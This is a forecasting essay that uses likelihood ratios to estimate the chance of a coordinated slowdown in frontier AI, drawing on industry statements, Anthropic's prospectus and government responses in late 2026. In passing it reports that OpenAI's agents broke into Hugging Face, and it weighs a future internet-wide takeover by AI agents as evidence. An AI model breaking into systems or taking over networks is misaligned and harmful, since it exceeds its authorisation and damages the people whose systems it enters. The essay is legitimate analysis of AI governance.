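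The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. Three of the five pledges came from OpenAI, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry. Meeting a research goal is also much easier than stopping a training run. OpenAI's pledge to halt is the only one of the five that both required a company to stop development and is known to have come due. Based on that case alone, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that a company keeps the next such pledge if OpenAI's counts as kept, and 33% if it doesn't.

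Some of the new arrangements should produce better evidence. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's yearly outside review will cover only whether the company followed its procedures, but a series of reviews would show how it treats its rules when they become inconvenient.

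## Updating on the statements of June to December 2026

Between June and December 2026, the heads of four of the five companies in the reference question spoke in favour of slower AI development, and one of those companies, Anthropic, sold shares to the public. A forecaster who began at 10% on 1 June has to decide how much to change that estimate. The likelihood ratios below are illustrative judgments. Each is conditional on earlier events, to avoid counting several reactions to the same scare as independent evidence.

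### Anthropic's call in June

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. Three days later it called for a mechanism that could slow or pause frontier development worldwide. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic's conditions were that its global peers agree and that the agreement be enforceable.

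The conditions made the call easy to make, because Anthropic would not have to give anything up until its rivals did. Amadori and two colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published a post that month titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented a related legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised it "substantial financial backing". But companies can test their models without slowing their training, and Amadori objected that only worldwide limits on development would prevent a catastrophe.

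Anthropic had already made its pause promises depend on competitors in February, so a call on similar terms was likely whether or not a slowdown was coming. If the chance of Anthropic making the call was 80% with a slowdown coming and 72% without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and the estimate rises from 10% to 10.9%. A forecaster who is impressed that a company asked for limits on its own product days after filing to sell shares might use a ratio as high as 1.3. One who accepts the critics' charge of "doom marketing", that Anthropic advertises its models by calling them dangerous, should stay at 1.0.

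### The break-in and the July letter

On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in was an event, not a statement, but it is included here because it prompted much of what people said afterwards. In the earlier calculation that started with an incident, a trigger event raised the chance that at least one route succeeds from 15.3% to 24.7%, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. The break-in killed no one and may not have been alarming enough to count as a trigger event, so a multiplier of 1.3 seems fairer, with a range of 1.1 to 1.8. This multiplier also covers the separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

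A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for tools to slow development if that became necessary, but did not ask their employers to slow down immediately. They had no power to stop a training run. Signing may have carried some risk at work, though less than if only a few people had signed.

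Employees still have influence, because the companies compete to hire them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he says, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this usually helps but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to seem a good fit, which would lead a rival to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

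After the break-in, a letter like this was likely in either kind of world. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 is reasonable, and 1.2 would be on the high side.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He added that progress would still seem fast. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons. AI systems increasingly help to build better ones, which could take progress beyond people's ability to understand and control it, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

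- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer would give independent outsiders employee-level access, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
- Global coordination: democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they could, although compliance would be hard to verify.

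Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can show whether a company has slowed down but can't force it to. The limits on training depend on other companies and governments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Amodei was not asking for a moratorium.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported him saying that pacing had been a major subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Pacing is not the same as stopping, and Altman's reply contained no written limit that would make pacing count towards the reference question.

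Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. An agreement on those terms would not count as a slowdown, because training would continue. The AI blogger Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the calls.

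The replies all responded to a single essay, so a forecaster should treat them as one cluster. Suppose Amodei would have written the essay in 50% of the worlds that lead to a slowdown and 40% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Suppose also that, given the essay, the three supportive replies had a 60% chance if a slowdown was coming and a 48% chance if it wasn't, a second ratio of 1.25. Zuckerberg's answer counts against a slowdown. If he would have joined in 30% of slowdown worlds and 16% of the others, his failure to join has a ratio of 70/84, or 0.83. The product of the three ratios is 1.3, which raises a 10% probability of a slowdown to 12.6%. Someone who treated the four supporters as independent, with a ratio of 1.25 each, would have reached 21%.

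Most reasonable views of the cluster imply multiplying the odds by 1.1 to 1.7. The upper limit comes from the company route, which began with a 30% chance that at least three companies would come to want a joint slowdown. If the September statements proved that three did, that figure would become 100%. The route's chance would then rise from 2.4% to only 8%, because the companies would still have to find legal cover, agree on terms and accept inspections. Adding those 5.6 percentage points to the running estimate of 10% multiplies the odds by about 1.7.

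### Safety cases and evaluators

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before any frontier RL run continues. This was more specific than Altman's reply because it named the activity that would have to wait. It could also be expensive for OpenAI, whose own runs would pause whenever a safety case was late or unconvincing. But if each company judges its own safety cases, the requirement would not be a shared arrangement, because no company would have to stop a run because of what happens at another.

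The proposal matters more as a possible part of a later agreement. Companies that already write safety cases could give them to the same auditor, under a rule that nobody trains until the auditor accepts them.

Progress on evaluators has been partial. OpenAI's November agreements give outsiders less access than Altman pledged. Anthropic's progress with its own evaluators is less clear. A ratio of 1.05, with a range of 1.0 to 1.2, seems right for the safety cases and the evaluators together.

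The table separates what each speaker offered to do alone from what depended on others.

| Speaker | Would do alone | Depended on others | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | No slowdown | Slowing or pausing if leading rivals verifiably did | Almost none until rivals agreed |
| Employees, July | No slowdown | Tools for slowing down | Some risk at work |
| Amodei, September | Admit evaluators | Common limits on progress | Less secrecy; possibly embarrassing findings |
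| Altman, September | Admit evaluators | Pacing, with no stated limit | The same |
| Musk and Hassabis, September | No promise reported | Support for Amodei's call | Almost none |
| OpenAI, late September | Write a framework for safety cases | A requirement on all developers | Delays to its own runs, if it applied the rule strictly |

Nobody in the table promised to hold back frontier training for a stated period. Most supported tools that would make a slowdown possible, which is useful because companies can't keep an agreement that nobody can check. But having the tools can also make it easier to continue training, because executives can tell themselves they will be able to stop later.

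### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The threat of investor lawsuits makes it more reliable than an essay. But the same threat leads companies to list every danger they can think of, so a warning that something might happen is weak evidence that it will. Warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

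Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to better protect it against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This is the closest thing in the filing to the event in the reference question. But Anthropic acted alone and had a commercial reason to protect its model, so the delay is only weak evidence that it would join a coordinated slowdown.

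Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors without similar limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes that warning and reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. With so much revenue coming from new models, Anthropic would lose a good deal by delaying the next one.

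In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit evaluators but won't pace its development alone, because it thinks measures other than evaluation have to cover the whole industry. He describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. In September, Amodei had given this same process as his first reason for slowing down.

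The two documents are consistent, because a company in the assurance game described earlier would write a filing like Anthropic's if it expected its rivals to keep going. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged this concern within its own organisation. The filing therefore supports the view that Anthropic would welcome an agreement, but gives investors no reason to expect one soon.

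Anthropic's contracts would make a long pause expensive, but they are a weaker argument against a pause of three months than against one of several years. By early November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other counts are lower because some of the deals are conditional or can be cancelled. If the payments were spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due during a 90-day pause. Anthropic could pay this from its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and could also bring in revenue by using idle training machines to serve customers.

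### The share sale and OpenAI's decision to wait

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They had sold for $83, rose as high as $115 and closed at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). These prices don't show that investors had dismissed the idea of a slowdown. If a joint 90-day pause would cut Anthropic's value by 20%, a 10% chance of one would lower the price by only 2%, which would be hard to detect in shares that fell 15% from their high on the first day. Index-tracking funds also buy shares without taking a view on AI policy, and analysts cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) expected them to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

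Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company has a legal duty to weigh its public mission as well as its stockholders' financial interests. The people who asked for pacing therefore still have the power to order it. They also have more to lose by doing so, because their combined stake of about 10% is worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Most other existing holders face limits on selling for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. If Anthropic paused its frontier training before then, many employees could see their shares lose value before they could sell most of them, which would make the pause a more credible signal.

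OpenAI stayed private in 2026. Altman may have wanted to keep the option of slowing down, since he argued that a private company can put other things ahead of its shareholders, but commercial caution explains the decision just as well. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 partly to see how the market received Anthropic, and The Paypers reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would be ready to list by 2027. In October, OpenAI was hurrying to secure money from private investors and telling them how fast it was growing.

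The prospectus, the share sale and OpenAI's delay have a combined ratio of about 0.95, with a range of 0.8 to 1.05. The ratio is below 1 mainly because Anthropic's business plan depends on faster AI research.

### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei turned to principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Amodei proposed five elements as a minimum for any effective law and opposed a broad federal override of state rules. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does this but says that at other times it doesn't.

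A chief executive who had called for pacing in September would probably have written a follow-up essay by the end of the year whether or not a coordinated slowdown was coming. The essay's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.0, unless it leads to a bill that limits training.

### Three explanations for the calls

People who welcome the statements can argue that the statements created shared knowledge. Several executives may already have been willing to slow down but unsure that their rivals would trust them to do it. Suppose company A thinks there is a 70% chance that company B would stop if B trusted A, but only a 60% chance that B does trust A. A then sees a 42% chance that B will stop, which is too low if A needs at least 50% before it would stop too. If public statements raise the chance that B trusts A to 80%, A sees a 56% chance, and stopping becomes the better choice. An agreement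 is then possible even though neither company has become more willing to slow down. This explanation fits September well, since the heads of four companies responded within days of one another, but it fits the next three months less well, because no draft of common limits on training appears to have followed.

David Sacks replied that the companies should slow down without asking permission, and the case for this is strong. A company that slows down alone avoids the antitrust problem. Anthropic's founders control the votes, and its cash would cover its commitments for the following year almost twice over. If they still choose to continue, a sceptic may reasonably conclude that they value the lead more than the time a slowdown would give them. But a company in an assurance game would also continue, so continuing to train doesn't prove that its call for a slowdown was insincere. Sacks's argument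 mainly shows that lack of power is a poor excuse for Anthropic. It has little bearing on the reference question, since a slowdown by one company could not produce a "yes".

The third explanation is that the leaders want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. They have good commercial reasons to want them. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Amodei replies that laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden. A limit on the largest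 training runs would affect the leaders first, so proposing one would count against this explanation, while a proposal confined to licences and audits would fit it.

Critics also connect the calls with Anthropic's share sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If Amodei's essay was meant to raise the share price, it did not obviously succeed. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but they lowered their estimates after the company briefed them on its finances.

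Of these explanations, only shared knowledge makes the September statements clearly more likely if a slowdown is coming. Companies that wanted to burden their rivals or please investors would have made them whether or not a slowdown was coming. A forecaster who finds those motives convincing should use a likelihood ratio near 1.1 for the statements as a group, or closer to 1.7 if shared knowledge is more convincing.

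### Six months without a slowdown

The statements up to November, together with the break-in, raise the estimate from 10% to about 18%. But six of the original 31 months have passed without the start of a slowdown that would satisfy the reference question. If the 18% was spread evenly over the 31 months, about 3.5 percentage points belonged to the months that have passed, which leaves 14.5 out of the remaining 96.5, or 15%. This is the same as multiplying the odds by 25/31, or 0.81, because a slowdown due at a random time in the 31 months had a 25 in 31 chance of not having started yet. Using the 28 months in which a slowdown could start and still last 90 days gives 14.7%.

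The even spread is a simplification. Three companies were unlikely to negotiate terms and inspection by Christmas, so most of the original chance probably lay in 2027 and 2028. If only 5% of it belonged to the first six months, the ratio would be 0.95 and the estimate would fall only to 17%. Either way, the estimate should fall gradually between pieces of news. A forecaster who raises it after every statement but never lowers it for the quiet weeks will end up with an estimate that is too high.

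### The estimate in December

Governments' responses also affect the forecast. Officials' cool reaction to antitrust exemptions might lower the chance of legal cover on the company route from 25% to 15%, which would cut that route's probability from 2.4% to 1.4%. If Trump's refusal and the Democrats' midterm victory roughly cancel out on the domestic route, and the talks with China change little, the total probability of the three routes falls from 6.5% to about 5.5%, a ratio of about 0.85. This estimate is very uncertain because the new Congress has not met yet.

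| Evidence | Range | Ratio used | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 1 June | | | 10.0% |
| Anthropic's June call | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.10 | 10.9% |
| Break-in and the companies' separate pauses | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.30 | 13.7% |
| Employees' letter | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 14.3% |
| September essay and replies | 1.1 to 1.7 | 1.30 | 17.8% |
| Safety cases and evaluators | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 18.5% |
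| Prospectus, share sale and OpenAI's delay | 0.8 to 1.05 | 0.95 | 17.8% |
| Amodei's second essay | 0.95 to 1.1 | 1.00 | 17.8% |
| Six months without a slowdown | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 14.9% |
| Governments' responses | 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.85 | 12.9% |

The running estimate in early December 2026 is therefore about 13%, with a reasonable range of 7% to 20%. Half a year of statements and events has moved it by only three points. The next table shows the results of changing one judgment at a time, for each of three starting estimates.

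| Change | Start at 5% | Start at 10% | Start at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Statements, prospectus and share sale carry no information | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| September cluster at 1.7 | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Break-in at 1.8 | 9% | 17% | 25% |
| Governments' responses at 0.6 | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Governments' responses at 1.1 | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| Little chance of a slowdown before 2027 anyway | 8% | 15% | 22% |
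| Four September supporters wrongly counted as independent | 12% | 22% | 31% |

The starting estimate affects the forecast more than any reasonable reading of a single statement does. Two forecasters who disagree about the December figure may therefore resolve more of their disagreement by comparing base rates than by arguing over what Altman meant.

Without other news, the estimate should fall from 13% to about 10% by 1 June 2027, 6% by 1 December 2027 and 3% by 1 June 2028. The observations below would move it faster. Each figure in the last column starts from 13% and excludes this decline over time.

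| Date | Observation | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10 January 2027, when the US–China trade truce expires | The two governments publish a text that proposes limits on training | 2 | 23% |
| By 31 January 2027 | The White House accord's minimum standards include a limit on training | 3 | 31% |
| By 31 January 2027 | The companies miss the accord's deadlines for auditors or standards | 0.8 | 11% |
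| By mid-May 2027 | Anthropic stops frontier training and offers to restart only on terms shared with rivals | 2 | 23% |
| By 30 June 2027 | Trump signs a law that lets a regulator suspend training | 5 | 43% |
| By 30 June 2027 | Evaluators report that OpenAI delayed a major run because its safety case was inadequate | 1.3 | 16% |
| By September 2027 | AI agents cause the kind of internet-wide takeover that Amodei warned in September 2026 could be possible within 6 to 12 months | 3 | 31% |
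| During 2027, if OpenAI files to sell shares | Its prospectus discloses a signed agreement that could halt its training | 4 | 37% |
| During 2027, if OpenAI files to sell shares | Its prospectus promises faster AI research and mentions no shared limits | 0.9 | 12% |

These ratios can't simply be multiplied together. If Trump signed a law because of an internet-wide attack, for example, the attack would already have made the law more likely, so the ratio for the law should be less than 5.
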